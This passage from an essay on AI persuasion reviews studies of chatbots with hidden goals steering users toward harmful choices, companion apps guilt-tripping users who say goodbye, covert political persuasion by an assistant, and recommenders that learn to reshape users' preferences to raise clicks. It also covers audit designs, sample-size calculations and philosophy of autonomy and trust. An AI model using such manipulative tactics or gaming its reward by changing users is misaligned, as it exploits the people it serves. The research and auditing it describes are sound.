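In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that this was not a properly randomised experiment. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's algorithm selected which members of each audience saw which advertisement, favouring people it predicted would respond. Those who saw a matching advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one in ways the researchers could not check. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that political and commercial advertisers use targeting on a large scale, although some studies find that it gives only a limited advantage.

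### What tailoring adds

Language models have made it easy to write a different message for every reader. In 2024, Matz and colleagues tested messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles, on subjects from consumer products to politics. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found the matched messages significantly more persuasive than messages without personalisation, and that the matched messages also had significantly more influence on outcomes such as willingness to pay.

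Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from personalisation. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some were trained on such data together with age, gender and political leanings. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive.

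The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A tester may therefore learn more from checking whether a chatbot's statements are true than from checking whether it tailors them to the user. The effects can also last. In the experiment that followed people up, 36 to 42 percent of the change in opinion remained a month later.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. People may rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. Also, a chatbot with no profile of the user can still respond to what the user types, so a profile probably adds less to a conversation than to a single message.

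An experiment can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring if it compares matching messages with mismatched ones, as in the beauty campaign, rather than with generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals personalised for the wrong reader did worse than generic appeals. Correctly personalised appeals did better than generic ones in only one of the two studies.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues studied tailored advice over a longer period, with 992 people discussing their relationships with a chatbot for five days. The chatbot had either their answers to a long questionnaire, their earlier conversations, or no information about them. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or regret more of what they had shared or decided. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice. But nobody had told these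 chatbots to push people towards a particular choice, so the trial is weak evidence about systems designed to sell something.

The profiles in these studies described fairly stable facts about people, such as their opinions and personalities. The shopping app exploits a passing state, and there is much less evidence about the effects of doing so. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received heart rate and pupil size data from the headset and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. People moved towards the chatbot's view in 53 percent of these conversations and 26 percent of the others.

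The difference is large, but the sample was very small. The researchers also removed the instruction to adapt whenever they removed the data, so nobody can tell which of the two mattered. The experiment needs to be repeated with more people before anyone relies on the result.

### A hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the options with one of three AI assistants. The first tried to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a set of psychological tactics.

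In the emotional problems, 42 percent of decisions shifted to a harmful option with each manipulative assistant, compared with 13 percent with the helpful one. In the financial problems, about 60 percent shifted with each manipulative assistant. The figure for the helpful assistant is 28 percent in the paper's results and 36 percent in its abstract, both well below 60 percent.

The psychological tactics made no significant difference to how many people shifted, which fits the results for Gemini. In both cases, giving the model a goal mattered more than telling it how to manipulate. Removing every mention of guilt or urgency from a chatbot's instructions may therefore change little if the chatbot still has the goal of selling.

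Between 76 and 87 percent of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, so a satisfaction survey would have missed most of the problem. However, the choices were hypothetical, and participants had nothing at stake. The experiment also compared a harmful assistant with a helpful one and had no group that decided without advice.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners. Some users say goodbye before they close the app, so the app can detect when they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often such apps try to stop people from leaving and how well this works.

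To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Five of the apps used emotional tactics in 37.4 percent of their replies to the goodbye, with rates from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. For example, a chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, imply that it would suffer, or hint at a secret. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to support mental wellbeing, used no such tactics in 200 replies.

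To measure how well these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built a chatbot and had 1,161 American adults talk with it for 15 minutes. Participants then chose a goodbye from a short menu, and the chatbot replied either with a plain farewell or with one of five tactics taken from the apps. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

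All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, and enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every tactic. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent, the person replied politely.

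This is better evidence of manipulation than a change of opinion would be, because many people stayed while saying they wanted to go. The evidence of serious harm is weaker, since a minute of extra chat matters little and some of the extra messages were complaints. The participants had only just started using the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how the same words would affect someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year.

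### From opinions to actions

Someone testing whether a shop manipulates people cares mainly about what those people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments provided no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss an effect on actions or predict one that doesn't occur.

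AI can also persuade people to give money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a model instructed to raise money for charity competed with professional canvassers. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers.

Advice from a chatbot had no such effect in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), by Maier, Wong and colleagues. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT pledged £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with another participant pledged £28.30, and those who discussed it with nobody pledged £30.40. The differences were not statistically significant.

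Yet participants rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. If such ratings predicted influence well, the chatbot should have changed more decisions. But it had instructions to give advice, not to raise money, and it usually approved of what the person already wanted to do. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few pounds.

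Most of these experiments put people into a conversation about the subject in question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally.

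This hidden campaign moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation about the policy, given to another group at the end, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In the hidden campaign, the assistant raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. Brief remarks in conversations about something else also seem to have persuaded few of the people who heard them.

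The hidden campaign also had a downside for the assistant's owner. The people the campaign targeted were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

The result is reassuring about attempts to slip politics into ordinary chatbot conversations, but less so about the shopping app, which needs no opening because every message it sends is about buying something. Velez and colleagues also gave their assistant fixed instructions, so it could not learn which users were easiest to persuade.

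### Auditing an adaptive system

Auditing a real system requires finding out what adaptation does to the people it affects most. A company can use its own records to do this, alone or with an auditor, as follows.

1. Record which message the app currently chooses for each user. Then pick a random group of users and stop adapting to them, so that they get only the plain reminder.
2. Compare the two groups as a whole, and then compare the subgroups most likely to be vulnerable. Choose the subgroups before looking at the sales.
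3. If the pressing message raises sales in a subgroup, find out what it works on by varying its wording and its hour separately.
4. Some weeks later, ask people in both groups whether they would make the same purchases again. Check returned goods as well, since many people will not answer.

Random selection in the first step makes the groups comparable. If the company instead compared this month's sales with last month's, a holiday or a pay day could cause the difference. Velez and colleagues had a comparison group of this kind, which used the same assistant without the hidden instructions.

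Some of the subgroups for the second step, such as people who are active after midnight, come from the inventory of vulnerabilities. Another is the users to whom the app sends the pressing message, since it has identified them as the most responsive. The auditor should list these users before stopping the adaptation, because afterwards only one group would still receive pressing messages and the app would collect different information about the two groups.

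The third step is needed because a rise in sales is evidence of influence, not of manipulation. If the pressing message sells just as well at noon as at midnight, tiredness probably doesn't explain the rise, though the message may still mislead people. If a plain reminder at midnight sells as well as the pressing message, the hour matters more than the wording, and the customers may be tired people or night workers who are glad of the reminder.

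Asking people later whether they regret their purchases helps to show whether a system manipulated them. The auditor should count regretted purchases per user, not per purchase. For example, adaptation might lead 100 vulnerable users to make 30 purchases and regret 18 of them, while 100 similar users without it make 5 and regret 1. The share of purchases that people regret triples, from 20 to 60 percent, but the rise in regretted purchases from 1 to 18 is a better measure of the damage. Counting per user is also fairer, because the two groups of users are similar, but adaptation changes which of them buy.

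People's answers can still be misleading, because they may defend a purchase to avoid feeling foolish or regret it because the price fell the next day. Comparing their answers with those of the group without adaptation helps with both problems, since members of that group also defend and regret their purchases. The comparison cannot fully correct for gradual changes the app has made to what people want.

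### How many users the test needs

In the shopping example, adaptation raises sales from 5.0 to 5.5 percent of all users, and from 5 to 30 percent among the 200 vulnerable ones. An auditor can estimate how many users each comparison needs with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of users in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who buy with and without adaptation. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between p₁ and p₂. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that the random variation in sales follows a bell curve.

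For all users, the square brackets contain 0.0520 + 0.0475 and the squared difference between the two sales rates is 0.000025, so the test requires about 31,000 users in each group. For vulnerable users, the brackets contain 0.21 + 0.0475 and the squared difference is 0.0625, so the test requires 33 users in each group.

The table adds the 1,000 users who are active after midnight, all of whom get the pressing message although only 150 are vulnerable.

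| Who is compared | Sales with adaptation | Sales without | Users needed in each group | Users available in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.5% | 5.0% | About 31,000 | 5,000 |
| Active after midnight | 7.05% | 5.0% | About 2,100 | 500 |
| Vulnerable users only | 30% | 5.0% | About 33 | 100 |

The app has only 10,000 users, so the first test is not feasible. With 5,000 people in each group, the test would have about a one in five chance of detecting the difference. A company could honestly report that adaptation had no significant effect on sales while the app was exploiting 200 people.

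The midnight group is also too small, because most of its members are not vulnerable and dilute the effect. More rounds of messages would help somewhat, though the auditor learns less from ten observations of one person than from one observation of each of ten people. The comparison among vulnerable users would almost certainly succeed if the auditor could find them, which is why the list of people who are sent the pressing message is so valuable.

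A group larger than 33 people is safer, because at a sales rate of 5 percent the auditor expects only one or two purchases among 33, and the normal approximation is rough with such small numbers. An auditor who examines 20 subgroups should also expect about one false alarm even if nothing is wrong. Dividing the permitted 5 percent risk of a false alarm among the 20 tests corrects for this and raises the requirement from 33 users to 62, which the app can still meet.

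The same arithmetic applies to the published trials. Hackenburg and colleagues' average gain of 0.43 points from personalisation could mean that nearly everyone moved a little, or that 2 percent of people moved by more than 21 points and the rest did not move at all. Nothing suggests that the second happened, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

### When the company's records are closed

Researchers, journalists and regulators often have to test a system without the company's records. They can open test accounts, as De Freitas and colleagues did. To examine the shopping app, they could view the same goods from paired accounts that differ in one respect, such as whether they are used at noon or at midnight. They would also have to use some accounts to buy something after a pressing message, because the app may not single out a user until it has recorded that response.

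Test accounts that resemble ordinary users are an inefficient way to detect targeted treatment. If the app targets 2 percent of users and the test accounts resemble a random sample, 100 accounts have a 13 percent chance of including none that the app would target. Investigators would need 149 accounts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. They will usually find the problem sooner with accounts that imitate a suspected vulnerability, but only if they have thought of the right one.

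Test accounts measure only a system's propensity to manipulate. They can show that an app sends pressing messages to people who are awake at midnight, but not how someone who is tired or worried about rent responds. To learn whether the messages change what people buy, an outsider needs real users who are willing to share their records, and a way to compare them with similar people who did not get the messages.

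## Judging harm to autonomy when the system changes what people want

If an audit shows that an app's late-night message sells more to tired people, the app has influenced what they buy. Anyone judging whether it has also harmed their autonomy has to ask how it affected their ability to decide and whether their wishes are still their own. This gets harder the longer people use a system, because the system may already have changed what they want.

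### Ends and reasons

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen and to act for reasons that are not their own. The first threatens the competency condition of autonomy, because it interferes with people's ability to think a choice through and act on it. The second threatens the authenticity condition, because people would disown those reasons.

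Imagine a user of the shopping app who has decided to save for a holiday. She opens the late-night message and buys a lamp. The message has drawn her away from a goal she had chosen, when she was too exhausted to weigh the lamp against the holiday. Another user has been planning for weeks to buy a winter coat, and buys it that night because the message makes him afraid of missing out. He gets what he wanted, but he acted out of a fear that he would disown in the morning.

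People usually complain about manipulative selling because it costs them money. Susser and colleagues take that loss seriously but consider it secondary. People who can decide for themselves generally look after their own interests, so financial loss often follows from lost autonomy. A refund for the lamp would repay the first user, but the app could do the same to her the next night.

In *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior*, Botes (2022) agrees with Klenk and Jeff Hancock that some online manipulation may leave a person's autonomy intact. For example, a user who sees through the late-night message and goes to sleep has suffered process harm, but she still made her own decision.

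### How much reflection autonomy requires

Most everyday choices come from habit or feeling, and Susser and colleagues count them as autonomous as long as the person would endorse the motive on reflection. It is easy to claim that someone would do so, but hard to check. The authenticity condition concerns the motive for a purchase, not the result, so the shopping company can't show that it is met by pointing out that most customers keep the goods. The man who bought the coat may be glad to own it and still object to having bought it out of a fear that the app provoked.

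An auditor can show people the message they received, explain why the app chose it for them, and ask whether they mind. Those who don't mind have probably lost little autonomy, but those who feel manipulated have a complaint even if they keep what the message persuaded them to buy.

### The influence of other people

Another objection is that this view of autonomy is too individualistic. On relational accounts, people become able to decide for themselves through their relationships with others, who teach them what an independent decision is and provide many of the options they choose from. Other people can also narrow those options, for example by expecting women or men to behave in certain ways. Susser and colleagues accept all this, so they do not treat every social influence on a person's wishes as a loss of autonomy.

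Relational accounts also help describe a harm that is hard to see in any one user. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) discusses research by Leonardo Bursztyn and others on people who would prefer a social media platform not to exist but stay on it because leaving would cut them off. Each may decide carefully, for a reason they would endorse given that their friends are there, yet the platform has made the alternatives worse for all of them. This need not be manipulation, but a judge who asked users one at a time only whether they had decided freely would miss the harm.

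### Manipulation for a person's own good

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms people even when it helps them reach goals they chose. They imagine someone who has struggled all their life with a bad habit and one day finds it gone. The person would be happy, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. A well-meaning manipulator who gets people to exercise makes them healthier but leaves them unable to understand their own behaviour.

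Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might choose better. Part of the value of a choice comes from making it yourself. They allow that manipulation may be justified, despite its harm to autonomy, when it is the only way to save someone's life, but they expect such cases to be rare.

The argument is much weaker when the person has asked for the influence. Someone who wants to stop smoking might install an app and agree to receive messages when she is likely to crave a cigarette. Like the shopping app, it exploits a moment of weakness, but the important difference is that she has approved the method as well as the goal. She also knows why her behaviour is changing and can withdraw her permission.

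### When people use more than they want

A system can also fail people whose wishes have not changed, because what they do is a poor guide to what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

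Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person browsing a feed. The person has a reflective side, which weighs the value of the feed against other uses of the time, and an impulsive side, which reacts to the latest item. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

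Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested, and W the value of the time the item takes up. After each item, the reflective side remains interested with probability q. The impulsive side carries the person on to the next item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Then, for a person who uses the feed at all:

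expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time before the reflective side has had enough. The second covers the time after that, when each further item subtracts W and adds nothing. If the expected net value is below zero, the person stays away and both figures are zero.

The table gives results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

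| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Moderately moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A session of 15 items can be worth either 7.5 or nothing to the user, so its length alone is not enough to determine its value. If the owner can change only the feed's moreishness, use peaks when the net value to users is exactly zero. Users quit if the feed becomes any more moreish, so as the owner increased moreishness, use would climb steadily and then collapse.

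The owner in this model wants to make users happy and harms them by misreading their behaviour. But if moreish content is also more valuable to the reflective side, making the feed more moreish can benefit the user up to a point. The model also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, which someone who enjoys acting on impulse might reject.

### Measuring the gap

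A 2020 experiment on about 2,000 American adults gives some idea of the size of the gap between what people do and what they want. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recorded how long participants used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day and in most cases could not be overridden immediately. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the experiment ended. On average, the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

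Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who could stop when they wanted to would have little reason to pay for a tool that restricts their use. The comparison group also repeatedly underestimated its future use, by about 4 percent.

In a separate part of the experiment, participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less per day while the payments lasted, and 12 minutes less per day in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended. So using less now makes people use less later, and presumably using more has the opposite effect. Taking this into account, Allcott and colleagues estimated that without self-control problems people would use these apps 48 minutes (31 percent) less per day. That estimate depends on an economic model, whereas the 22-minute figure came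 directly from the experiment.

Participants again varied widely around the average. According to the 2026 paper, self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

The 2026 paper uses the same experiment, so it does not measure the gap again. Short videos have spread widely since 2020, and Allcott and colleagues think they may be among the most engaging features of social media. The participants were adult volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. However, weighting the sample to resemble the US population raised the estimate.

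People who use an app too much would not necessarily be better off without it. Paying people to cut down improved an overall index of their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better, but had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. In a newer experiment, people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for five weeks longer than others gained about 0.05 standard deviations on a similar index.

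These results are evidence that many people fail to act on their own intentions, which bears on the competency condition for autonomy. They give no evidence that adaptation is to blame, because the experiment did not compare adaptive feeds with fixed ones. Even before software chose what they watched, people watched more television than they meant to.

### From 20 minutes to 90

Suppose a woman joins a video service and wants to spend 20 minutes a day on its feed. Months later, she wants to spend 90 minutes and does. She has no self-control problem, because she does what she wants.

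One way to measure how badly the feed serves her is to square the gap between the minutes she wants and the minutes she spends. Squaring gives large gaps much more weight than small ones and treats too little time the same as too much. If she spends 90 minutes on the same feed in a day, this loss is (20 − 90)², or 4,900, when judged by her starting wish, and (90 − 90)², or 0, when judged by her final wish.

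She may never have noticed much wrong. Suppose the feed keeps her 10 minutes longer than she wants each day, and after a month she comes to want that longer time. At first she wants 20 minutes and spends 30, then she wants 30 and spends 40, and so on. Judged by what she wants at the time, her daily loss is only 100 for seven months and then disappears. If the company asked her every month whether she was spending about the right amount of time on the feed, her answers would give it little cause for concern.

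Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general account of this problem. Developers usually train a system to maximise one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the person wants it. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions and can change from one round to the next. If x is what the system does in a round and R is the score, the designer might maximise any of these totals:

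- by starting wishes: the sum of R(θ at the start, x) over all rounds
- by wishes at the time: the sum of R(θ in that round, x) over all rounds
- by final wishes: the sum of R(θ at the end, x) over all rounds

For the feed, R is minus the squared gap. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best under every reward function a person could come to have. The designer then has to choose between the woman's judgement when she joined and her judgement after she has changed.

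### Systems that gain by changing people

A system that maximises satisfaction, judged by what people want at the time, can score higher by changing what they want. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. By the third round the total is positive, so a system that plans at least three rounds ahead does best by converting him. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come closest to judging satisfaction this way.

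Judging a system by people's final wishes gives it even more freedom, because it ignores how they felt before they changed. The standard way of training chatbots on human ratings is similar, since people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that chatbots should track each user's changing preferences, partly out of respect for autonomy, but concedes that this risks manipulation. Such tracking respects autonomy only if the system can tell which changes it caused, and it cannot do so from a record of only the latest preference.

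Judging a system by what people wanted at the start is also unsafe. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn to increase its reward by changing its users. Unlike the shopping app's bandit, this algorithm learns how each action affects its reward in later rounds as well as the current one. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click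 on articles from their own, as some studies of social media suggest.

The algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then recommended mostly articles from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them. This hardened the users' views, so they clicked more often when the algorithm switched to articles from their own side. It did something similar to every type of user except the centrist.

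The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the result is not evidence that real feeds polarise people this way. It does show that an algorithm can find such a strategy for getting more clicks if one exists, even when that means getting fewer at first.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering by comparing what a system learned with what it would have learned if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the system would have recommended something different in any situation under that second condition, it exploits its power over those preferences. This test does not require guessing at intentions or deciding which preferences are better. But a good music course might also fail it, if it assigned dull exercises early on because they would help students enjoy harder pieces later.

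### The reader of long novels

Suppose a woman reads novels for 20 minutes a day. A friend lends her some long ones, and after several months she wants to read for 90 minutes a day and does. The loss is 4,900 measured by her starting wish and 0 measured by her final wish, the same as for the user of the feed. Relying on starting wishes therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that the friend harmed her as much as the feed harmed its user.

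No formula that uses only minutes wanted and minutes spent can distinguish the two cases, because the numbers are the same in both. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, showing that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. Anyone judging the harm therefore needs another fact about the person or how she changed.

One way to judge the harm is to compare what a user wants now with what she would have wanted without the system's influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) would ideally compare users with people who could take in all the available content and freely shape their own preferences. No such people exist, so the paper approximates them with users who get random recommendations.

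In one simulation, a recommender that planned for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but −0.08 when the researchers judged its recommendations by users' starting preferences and −1.09 when they used the preferences that users would have developed with random recommendations. When they trained it to do well on all three measures, engagement fell to 5.28, while the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. A modest loss of engagement could therefore greatly reduce unwanted change, at least for simulated users whose preferences changed by rules the researchers chose.

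With real people, a company can estimate the preference shift (the change the system causes in what users want) by using a randomly chosen comparison group. If similar users with a feed that does not adapt come to want 30 minutes, then adaptation accounts for 60 of the 70 extra minutes. This comparison measures how much the system influenced users, but not whether the influence harmed them. The novel reader might also have ended up at 30 minutes without her friend, and most people would think the friend did her a favour.

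Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a stricter standard, under which a system may influence people only if every version of them, before and after any change, would find the result at least as good as having no system. This protects the user of the feed. If she would otherwise have spent 20 minutes a day, any other amount is worse by her original preferences, so only 20 minutes is acceptable. The same reasoning would forbid the friend from lending the novels. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many cases the standard would not allow a system to take any action.

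### Asking the person who has changed

Informed endorsement gives the person more say. Someone explains to the user how the feed influenced her and asks whether she still wants to spend 90 minutes on it. If she is horrified, she does not endorse her wish, which is good evidence of harm. If she is content, her answer is harder to interpret, because the feed has shaped the person giving it. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would say that he is glad to know the truth, and he would use his new beliefs to judge any explanation of how he came to hold them.

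Still, anyone judging the harm has to consider what the person thinks after the change. Someone who has come to love novels would be right to resent being told that her love of them did not count because she had not always had it. Education, friendship and falling in love all change what people want, and most people judge such changes afterwards.

A better question is whether a person approves of how her wants changed. A reader whose friend openly recommended books could put them down, and she came to want more because she found something in them. A video feed may have learned which clips kept its user watching after she had meant to go to bed. She can be content with her 90 minutes of viewing and still object to being kept watching that way. Another user may have followed the same feed from one woodworking lesson to the next because she was learning something, and so have no objection. The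 answer can therefore differ between two users of the same system.

Carroll and colleagues note that their mathematics represents such views only indirectly, and suggest letting the reward function score changes in preferences as well as outcomes. But a system could also change how people feel about being influenced, and people easily forgive influence when they like the result.

For this reason, a company should ask users before their wants change as well as after. Few people can predict what they will come to love. The novel reader might have said that she had no wish to read more, but she could have said whether she would let a friend recommend books. Similarly, a new user of the feed cannot predict how much she will want to watch in a year, but she can say whether the feed may choose clips because they keep her watching after she meant to stop.

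Allcott and colleagues similarly distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would rather do without the addictive ones. A company can observe this difference by letting users set limits for the next day. A user who spends 90 minutes today and sets tomorrow's limit at 30 has a self-control problem. If she sets it at 90 instead, her use matches what she wants, but this doesn't explain how she came to want it.

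### Months of messages from the shopping app

The shopping company can study its own influence in the same way. When people join, it can ask how much they plan to spend each month and whether it may send them offers late at night because they are more likely to buy then. It can withhold adaptive messages from a random group and ask everyone the same questions a year later. If people who got adaptive messages plan to spend much more than the others, the messages have probably changed what they want. The company should then show some of them how it chose their messages and ask whether they approve.

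The company should look separately at the answers of the 200 users who are vulnerable to the late-night message, since an average over all users could hide a change in what they want. It should also repeat the questions, because people's values and circumstances change. Botes argues that respecting people's autonomy means respecting them over time, not only at a single point of contact.

A user may refuse late-night offers when she joins, then say a year later that she enjoys them. A friend with nothing to gain could reasonably accept her new view. The company has a weaker claim to rely on it, because it profits from the change and may have produced her approval by sending the offers she refused. Unless it asked her permission before it began sending them, it should treat her first answer as binding.

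## Deciding whether trust in the system is warranted

A user who refuses late-night offers has to count on the shopping company to respect her answer, since she cannot see how the app chooses the messages it sends her. Whether her trust is warranted depends on what she expects the company to do and what reason it has to do it.

### Reliance and trust

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), defines trust as reliance on another person's goodwill, which gives that person an opportunity to do harm. She calls it "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Reliance alone means counting on something to work. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers may have to go on buying there, and they can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them.

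Broken trust feels different from failed reliance. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed but not betrayed them, because they relied on his routine, not his goodwill.

People usually trust someone with something in particular, and within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped those limits, even if he means well. Similarly, a shopper may trust a shop with her card number without trusting it to decide when she is ready to see an offer.

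Goodwill is a lot to expect of a company, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected that it is a lot to expect even of a doctor, whom patients may trust for her professionalism alone. Russell Hardin's account requires no goodwill. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which the research project InterPARES Trust quotes, he says that I trust you because I think you have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. You want our relationship to continue, so you make my interests part of yours.

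The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him well, but only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They would object if they knew, but since they don't, he can ignore that objection and keep them by serving their other interests. They can rely on him for decent treatment, yet he is not trustworthy. Likewise, wanting to keep its customers gives a company a reason to serve their interests only where they would notice if it didn't.

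Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that people can have in objects, which is to rely on them without stopping to ask whether they will work. A novice climber relies on the rope while worrying about it, whereas an experienced one has stopped thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Small surprises do not end this trust, because people who have it resist asking again whether the object will work. People need it because nobody has time to check everything.

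Trust also exposes users to interference. Nguyen's household keeps a shared shopping list in an online document, and whoever is in the shop buys whatever is on it. If Google, which stores the list, added an item, the household might well buy that too.

### The feed, the chatbot or the firm

On Baier's account, nobody can trust a feed, because a feed has no goodwill. A chatbot's statement that it cares about the user is poor evidence of goodwill, because a developer can train a model to produce those words however the service treats people. Users could still trust the firm. The philosopher Katherine Hawley understands trust as relying on someone to keep a commitment, and she extends this account to organisations. On that view, a company that promises not to send late-night offers has made a commitment that users could trust it to keep.

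Hardin's account also points to the firm, which may want to keep its customers for years. The shopping app's algorithm, however, gives no weight to whether a user will still be a customer next year. Engineers could reward it for keeping customers, but that alone would not make it safe. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender planned ahead and learned to harden its users' political views.

Nguyen thinks people can trust the feed itself. Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, holds that someone who feels betrayed by a phone is really angry with its makers. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, not what the manufacturer intended. Besides, the makers of learning algorithms often do not understand what they have made.

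Both replies are especially relevant to adaptive systems. The shopping app has changed since its release as it has learned from every purchase, and its staff may sincerely believe that it only sends reminders. The shop may also profit when its app takes advantage of someone, whereas a rope manufacturer does not profit when its rope fails. Anyone deciding whether to trust the app therefore has to examine both what the software now does and what the company gains from it.

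Nguyen's account explains how people come to trust a system, but not whether they should. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they make each new device or service part of their lives without considering what they are accepting. Even careful users may not know when a search engine they trust has changed.

### Susser's argument

Susser argues that people have little reason to trust adaptive choice architectures unless something guarantees that nobody is using them to manipulate or exploit. The argument has five steps:

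1. Designers of adaptive systems have great power over users' decisions.
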